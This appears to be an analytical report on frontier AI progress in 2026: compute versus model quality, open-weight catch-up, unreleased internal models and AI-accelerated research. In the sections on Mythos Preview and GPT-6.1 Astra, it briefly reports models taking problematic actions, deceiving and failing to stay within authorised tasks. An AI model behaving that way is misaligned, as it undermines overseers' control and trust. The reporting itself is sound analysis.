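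Release dates predicted scores better than any of these predicted rankings. Epoch AI fitted a trend to record-setting models released up to June 2026. The trend predicted a score of 165 for early September, and Astra's first published score was 166. For the week of Fable 5.2's release, it predicted 168, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174, and the model scored at the very top of that range. The trend could not have predicted that Astra would come from OpenAI and Fable 5.2 from Anthropic.

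### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta is the clearest case of a developer with plenty of chips and disappointing models. Llama 4 Maverick, which it released in April 2025, scored 133.0 on Epoch AI's index when the best public model scored 144.6, which put Meta about ten months behind. Meta had no new model on the index for the next year.

Meta responded by changing its people and organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then recruited researchers from across the industry for a new division. The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and beat all its rivals on a difficult health benchmark, but Meta admitted that it was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks.

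Muse Spark scored almost 20 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick, which is about seventeen months of progress in twelve months. Meta's compute also grew in that year, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the new team. But Meta already had a lot of compute when it released Llama 4, and the model still failed.

Since then, Meta has gained on the leader on only one of the two indices. On Epoch AI's, it was 6 points behind in April 2026 and 7 behind in August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that Meta rose from 43 to 54 points in four months, which tied it with SpaceXAI for third among American developers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the next version 61 points on a revised scale, 5 behind the leader, compared with a gap of 9 in July.

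SpaceXAI provides stronger evidence that more compute leads to better models. Less than a year after the large Colossus 1 cluster opened, the young company released Grok 4, which scored 146.9, just behind the leading model, OpenAI's o3-pro, at 147.5.

SpaceXAI then lost ground. Its best model was 4 points behind the leading model in February 2026 and nearly 9 behind in July, before Grok 4.6 narrowed the gap to about 6 in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Grok 4.6 effectively level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a fifth of the price for generated text, while Epoch AI's index puts it 5 points below Sol.

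SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic suggests that having better models also helps a developer get more compute. A developer with better models earns more from each chip, so it can outbid others for chips. Over time, this would make compute and model quality rise together even if extra compute did little to improve the next model. A forecaster who sees that the developers with the most compute have good models can therefore overestimate how much compute improved those models.

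Owning or making chips is an even weaker guide to who has the best models. Nvidia designs most of the chips that the leading developers use, but its own Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143.1 in June 2026, 19 points behind Fable 5.

### Chinese developers with much less compute

According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese developers also have less money to rent additional compute. Epoch AI reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

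Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. In mid-August that was slightly above the best public models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, though the intervals overlap. OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March, so Moonshot was a little over four months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) placed Kimi K3 third in the world, with 57 points compared with 60 for Fable 5. Google had no model above 50 on that index at the time.

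Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, by 6 to 7 months. In October the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Mythos Preview had 165, and the leaders in October had 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

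The true delay may be longer than benchmark scores indicate, because Epoch AI notes some evidence that the makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. When Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

A model several months behind can still do serious harm. In a controlled experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. It failed to do the same with Google's Chrome.

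*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers with fewer chips keep up. A leading developer finds a new method and releases a much better model. Competitors then work out the method, reproduce it and close the gap. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

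Three eras are very little evidence for a trend. The researchers measured how long competitors took to match the first leading model of each era. By then, the leader has usually released a better model, so a fall in catch-up time does not mean that the current gap is shrinking at the same rate.

Competitors can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of another company's model. The original developer has already used the compute needed to find good ways of answering, and the competitor gets the results for the price of the requests. But a competitor can only distill a model it has access to, so a developer that keeps its best model private for three months also delays anyone who hoped to train on its answers.

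Z.ai's example gives a rough idea of how much these shortcuts might help. In September 2025 its GLM-4.6 scored 141.3, a level that OpenAI's o1 had passed nine months earlier. Z.ai's rate of spending on R&D compute in early 2025 was roughly a fourteenth of OpenAI's in 2024, the year OpenAI released o1.

If improved methods make training 3.6 to 6 times as efficient each year, waiting nine months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about three to four. That leaves another factor of three to five unexplained. OpenAI spent some of its budget on other products and on failed experiments that Z.ai did not have to repeat. Distillation and tuning to benchmarks could account for part of the rest, but the spending figures do not show how much each contributed.

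### The case for compute

Compute still seems to matter. Thirteen models set a record on Epoch AI's index when they came out between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them came from the three developers with the highest compute estimates. OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have come close to the record, but part of their progress depended on the leaders' discoveries.

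A company's compute seems to be a much better guide to whether it can compete to build the best model than to whether it will succeed. A company with a few hundred million dollars a year for chips can match the previous year's leading model. But so far, every company that has set a new record has spent billions or belonged to a company that does.

The public index may also understate the advantage of compute, because it compares released models and a developer's best model may still be internal. In early September, for example, Google's best public model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra. After Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, the gap was 3 points. Google cannot have made up most of a year's progress in six weeks, and business partners had been using Argon since 30 September. Google had released only its smaller and cheaper models since February, so its low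 rank in August partly reflected its release schedule.

If Mythos Preview was about as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, Anthropic was roughly 4 points ahead of OpenAI's best public model on the day of the announcement. Counting Mythos Preview, which was restricted, would put Anthropic in the lead two months earlier and weaken the match between compute and capability in April. The match would improve again if OpenAI had an even stronger model that it was not showing to anyone, which the public scores cannot rule out.

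## What is known about the models that developers have not released?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of models that the public could not use. Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining loss for 13 models on 22 November, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. Other evidence about unreleased models comes from safety documents, a cancelled release, research results and people who talk to reporters.

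### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measures loss on its own code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, it does so because the company knows that this code has never been public, so a model cannot have memorised it during training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

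| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The loss for GPT-4.5 comes from oaoage and the others from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

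Small differences in average loss compound because they apply to every fragment of text. Over 100 fragments, GPT-4's average loss of 0.91 corresponds to a probability of e⁻⁹¹ for the whole text, and the newer model's loss of 0.76 to e⁻⁷⁶. The newer model therefore gives the correct text a probability about three million times as high.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months, while at the earlier rate the same drop would take roughly three years.

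The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes the loss curve OpenAI published for its models. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 had a far lower loss than any of them. The internal model had a lower loss still. So when OpenAI published the curve, about a week after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, it had a stronger pretrained model than its best public one.

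The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve may be a measurement artefact. The blog post doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test uses only a small amount of text. A small test makes each figure less precise, but because OpenAI uses the same text for every model, an unusual selection of code would mostly shift all the figures together. A false bend could arise more easily if AI wrote some of the test code, because newer models trained on similar AI-written code would then do better on the test without being more capable in general.

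Loss has a clear advantage over chip counts as evidence about an unreleased model because it falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in the same post, prefers loss to compute for this reason.

### Anthropic's three internal models

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Three of these date from August, September and November 2026. Two of the three reportedly have a lower loss than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

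At least one of those two must date from August or September. If the dates mark the end of pretraining, Anthropic had a model with a lower loss than Fable 5.2 at least 40 days before it released Fable 5.2. The curve does not show why Anthropic had not released the newer model. The company may not have finished its reinforcement learning, or may have found the model too expensive or too dangerous to offer.

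It also does not show how useful the internal models are. A model with a very low loss may have had little or no reinforcement learning, which can be slow and expensive to add. Epoch AI says this is why OpenAI did not scale up reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 in 2025. An internal model could therefore have a lower loss than Fable 5.2 and still be worse at most jobs, though it would probably be better if it had the same later training.

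### Why the two companies' figures are not comparable

Kaplan and Pachocki each measured loss on their own company's code. Some code is more repetitive, and any model will predict that code better.

The companies may also divide text into fragments differently, so two models that predict the same text equally well can have different average losses per fragment. Suppose the total of −ln p over 1,000 characters of code is 200 for both models. If one company's software splits the code into 250 fragments and the other's splits it into 200 longer ones, the average losses are 0.80 and 1.00, which makes the second model look much worse.

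Faisal writes that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Even a curve's steepness partly depends on the units, so in the example a 10 percent improvement lowers one company's loss by 0.08 and the other's by 0.10. Outsiders can compare when each company's progress sped up and by what proportion its loss fell, but they can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the stronger internal model.

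The same difficulty could affect OpenAI's curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected its figures for the change. If it did not, and the newer method produces longer fragments, the curve understates the progress between those two models. The change would not explain the rapid fall in 2026, which came long afterward.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading developers, but note that a developer could make its model's loss misleadingly high. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. A developer that wanted to hide its progress would use a subtler version of this method.

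### What loss misses

Kaplan's reply compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four, but only the third-highest score. The ranking does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, because Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar scores on its public index (142.7 and 147.1). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by up to 10 points.

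o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. overfeed.news reports OpenAI's statement that this kind of reasoning does not reduce perplexity. To measure loss, a developer checks how well the model predicts each fragment immediately, so a model that is good at working through problems gets no credit for it.

Loss is more informative when two models have had similar training after pretraining. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. At that ratio, a model with a loss of 0.76 would score about 178 before any training in reasoning, while Fable 5.2, with such training, scored 174 on the public index. The ratio therefore cannot hold down to that loss unless some internal model is far ahead of the public ones.

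More recent models can differ greatly in capability even when their loss is similar. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computation per answer, scored 161.7 on the public index in April 2026. That is about 25 points above Anthropic's score for GPT-4.5, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

A forecaster also cannot tell from an internal model's loss which skills the model has. For example, a government that learned that a model had a loss of 0.72 still would not know whether it could break into a power company's network. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, reports that Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation, but he made that match after GPT-3.5's abilities were already known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, remarked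 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes the gap between loss and evaluations that people could act on.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented withheld model is Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities and behaviour Anthropic describes in a *System Card* (2026) of more than 200 pages. According to the card, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because it was worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. Staff got access to an early version on 24 February 2026.

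Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, for defensive security work. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction, so another developer with a similar policy could have released a similar model to the public or kept it secret.

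Anthropic, a leading developer, had Mythos Preview, a model with dangerous skills, for six weeks before telling the public about it. It also gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to the model for testing. This makes the evidence of its skills much stronger than a loss figure, which only describes the model before its later training.

Most published tests cover the model's final version. Anthropic's staff had been using earlier versions, and the company reports that some of these took problematic actions. A government that read only the results for the final version would therefore learn little about the risks inside the company during those six weeks.

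Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5. In the apps, when Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did about equally well on tests of developing attacks, and Mythos 5 did far better.

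Anthropic had released the model but used filters to withhold its most dangerous skill. Someone who tested only the public version would have concluded that the company's models were no better at hacking than its previous generation. Anthropic said that breaking the filters was extremely difficult but not impossible.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

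The decision shows that OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra close to release by late September and that poor behaviour was enough to stop the release. The decision provides almost no evidence about how capable the model was. It may have been only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra, which was already public.

The case shows that forecasts based on compute can get release dates wrong. OpenAI had already used the chips to train GPT-6.1 Astra, and a forecaster could have estimated the size of the run and the date it would finish, but the public still got nothing from it in October. GPT-6.2 Astra may have reused much of the work, in which case the compute affected the public only after a delay.

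### The 3-SAT result

Developers sometimes reveal what an internal model can do by publishing its research. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, and researchers had widely assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the formula's size. Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm, which disproves that assumption, on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI also disproved the assumption.

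The solution is strong evidence of the model's ability, because other researchers can check the mathematics without access to the model. It shows that on 16 October Anthropic had a model that could, at a minimum, solve a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. A loss of 0.76 is much weaker evidence of what a model can do.

The result is weaker evidence of how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. The internal model may have been Fable 5.2, which came out 24 days later. A public model might also have found the algorithm with enough attempts, since a company can run its own models on one problem for far longer than most customers would pay for. To separate the model's ability from the effort behind the result, outsiders would need to know how many attempts Anthropic made and how much inference compute it used.

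Developers also choose which results to publish. A company is likely to announce a mathematical breakthrough but may keep a new training method secret because publishing it would help competitors. Published discoveries are therefore better evidence of an internal model's ability in mathematics than of how much it contributes to AI research.

### What employees fear

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were alarmed by their companies' internal models. More than two dozen sources told her that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, according to the opening of her report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too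 Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026).

Two dozen sources are enough to establish serious debate inside the companies. Their accounts fit the loss curves, which also show that both companies had stronger pretrained models than the public did. But the number of sources does not show how many employees share the fear, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

The employees may be right that the models are dangerous but wrong that the companies can never release them. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use. Two months later it released to the public a model that was at least as capable, with safeguards that blocked the most dangerous uses. The fears expressed in November were about newer models, for which such safeguards might not be enough. They could also be about how a model behaves on its own, and filtering customers' requests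 would not stop a model from misbehaving while it works for the company.

### How long models stay inside the company

Developers rarely announce when their staff start using a model. The few dated cases from 2026 give some idea of the delay:

| Model | Earliest known date | Wider access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, staff use | 7 April, selected partners | 42 days |
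| Claude Fable 5, counted from Mythos Preview | 24 February, staff use | 9 June, public | 105 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, business partners | 13 October, public | at least 13 days |
| Anthropic's 3-SAT model | 16 October, research result | 9 November, if it was Fable 5.2 | at least 24 days |
| Anthropic's August model | August, on the loss chart | still internal on 4 December | at least 95 days |
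| Anthropic's September model | September, on the loss chart | still internal on 4 December | at least 65 days |

The second row measures how long the public waited for Mythos Preview's level of capability. It is not the delay for a single model, because Fable 5 was a new model rather than Mythos Preview with safeguards. Google's own staff presumably used Gemini 4 Argon before the company's business partners did, so the real delay was longer than 13 days.

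The last two cases affect the estimate most. Counting only released models would underestimate the typical delay, because it would leave out the models that companies keep unreleased longest. If Anthropic releases its August model in February 2027, the delay will be about six months, but if it never releases the model, there will be no release date from which to calculate a delay.

A reasonable estimate from these cases is that developers use a model internally for one to two months before a normal release, and for three months or more when they hold it back. The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Exact dates are available for Mythos Preview only because Anthropic wrote about an unusual decision. The dates on the loss chart may mark the end of pretraining, in which case the delay included some reinforcement learning and testing, not only use of a finished model.

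At 14 points a year, a 42-day delay corresponds to about 1.6 points on the capability index, and a 105-day delay to about 4 points. A four-point difference is enough to change how several of the leading developers rank.

### Why the gap may grow

The gap in capability between released and unreleased models can grow even if the delay before release stays the same. At the rate of improvement before 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss would have fallen by about 0.006 in 105 days. At the 2026 rate, it falls by about 0.045 in the same period, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

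Safety work may also lengthen the delays. Anthropic took 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview to release a model of the same class with filters strong enough for general use. As models become more capable, developers have more dangerous skills to test and block, and the tests become harder. A company that finds bad behaviour late may have to retrain the model or, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, abandon the release.

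A developer may find a very large model too expensive to offer to millions of customers but worth running for a few thousand employees. It can use the model to write training text for a smaller one, or only for research problems where a better answer is worth the cost. When chips are scarce, serving the large model to the public also takes capacity away from other products, which gives the developer another reason to release the smaller model and keep the larger one for internal use.

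Developers also have a competitive reason to hold models back, because rivals can learn from a released model's answers. Fable 5 has filters against distillation and against helping to develop other leading models. Anthropic wrote that it was concerned about speeding up developers that might lack comparable safeguards. Because of these filters, Anthropic's own researchers can use the model for AI research in ways that outsiders cannot, even after its release.

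The main pressure to release models is financial. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. When a rival releases a better model, customers can switch within days. OpenAI and Anthropic released their November models about a week apart, which suggests that neither could comfortably wait. This pressure would weaken if an internal model became more valuable for developing the next model than for serving customers, or if both companies agreed to hold back their strongest models.

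Larsen and colleagues warn that delaying releases builds up unused capability. If a company keeps several generations of models internal and then releases the latest, people who had followed only the public models would see a sudden jump in capability, even if progress inside the company had been steady.

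## Could a lead in compute widen through AI-run research?

A developer that keeps its best model internal can use it to help build the next one. If this speeds up research, a developer with more compute could turn a small lead into a large one before rivals notice. This argument has five steps, each of which depends on a premise that could be false.

1. The developer finishes a stronger model and gives it to its own researchers first. This helps only if the model is better at research than anything rivals can use.
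2. Having more chips, the developer runs more copies of the model and more experiments. The copies must do useful work without repeating one another's.
3. The extra work produces better training methods sooner. This fails if people's judgement or the supply of chips for experiments holds research back.
4. Better methods produce a better next model. The methods must work at full size, and rivals must not copy them first.
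5. The next model speeds up research again. It must help enough to make up for the fact that researchers find the easy improvements first.

There is some evidence that an unreleased model gives its developer an advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its release and that it let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Those were product plans, and he had an interest in praising the model. However, within days of Astra's release, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, produced by a more capable internal model running as roughly 10,000 agents at once.

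### Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, until June 2026, agents used by the company's researchers worked fewer hours in total than the researchers themselves. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

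These figures don't show how much agents sped up research. OpenAI's compute had grown too, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. If agents finished 80 percent of a project instantly and the rest took people as long as before, the project would take a fifth of the original time, and adding more agents would not shorten it further.

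Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI performs. According to the Chinese news report on its September measurements, Claude leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI R&D. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that researchers' effective output must still have more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

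In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses doubt that the model was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. People are also poor judges of their own speed, which METR (2026) gave as one reason an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk.

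Anthropic's tests of the models themselves show more clearly where AI helps. In one test, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest an alternative. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic chose only moments when people had gone wrong, this does not show that the model has better judgement than its researchers. But the best model's score five months earlier had been 51 percent, so the models were improving.

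### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

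METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

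The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself) that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace.

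METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, the company would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Epoch AI links the arrival of reasoning models to faster progress across the industry. Their arrival does not by itself explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025, because developers had already been releasing them for about a year.

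Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80 percent is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

progress = labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling both research labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If AI doubled Anthropic's research labour and the company doubled its R&D compute to match, the added AI labour alone would account for less than half of the gain.

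Anthropic spent at least twice as much per month on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. However, its total compute spending had been growing about fourfold a year since 2023, including during the slower period. Tadepalli's explanation works only if R&D compute began to grow faster, and the public spending figures are too rough to show that.

METR has seen better evidence but cannot publish much of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further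 acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot verify this, and METR itself thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had been more cautious in the public version of its report in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

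### Choosing experiments well

A developer can get more from its chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill did not affect the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 H100-hours. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

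Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the experimental compute. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

At that rate, a developer with a three-month private lead could get twice as much from each chip it uses for experiments as a rival using public models. OpenAI's chip fleet was only 1.46 times the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, so such a lead could matter more than the difference in chips.

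However, the tasks were tiny by industry standards. The newer models became much faster at reaching a result that a good researcher would also reach, but the best models' final scores kept doubling at the same rate throughout, about every 14.6 months.

### Can research effort replace compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, whether by people or agents, and both matter equally at the start, then effective research effort F is:

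F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back the other. Two values show how much this matters:

| Labour | Compute | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 33 | 3.9 |

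If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour produces 30 times as much research effort, and doubling the compute then adds only 8 percent. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour only doubles research effort, and doubling the compute nearly doubles it again. Tadepalli's formula falls between these cases, with σ equal to 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

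Their second method accounts for the growth of leading models. A researcher may need to test an idea on a model close to full size, and such experiments became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. This method estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

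The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that both of them helped write, calls the findings inconclusive.

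Past discoveries suggest that many ideas need little compute. Barnett found that about half of the 36 pretraining improvements he catalogued would have been possible on eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 running at 35 percent of its peak 16-bit speed could repeat them in about a day and a half.

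Barnett counted only published experiments, which left out most failed attempts and the later, larger-scale tests that can decide whether an idea is useful. When Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of compute. Two people had closed 23 percent in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

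Compute for experiments also seems to be scarce inside OpenAI. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them in one kind of research fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, which suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting.

### Which developer would gain most?

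If compute is the bottleneck, the developer with the most chips gains most from AI-run research. Every leading developer can run more agents than it can supply with experiments, so its research speed depends mainly on how many chips it has for experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's estimated lead over Anthropic in R&D compute was only about 21 percent, but its lead over smaller developers was much larger. Outsiders who tracked chips would have some warning of which company was about to pull ahead.

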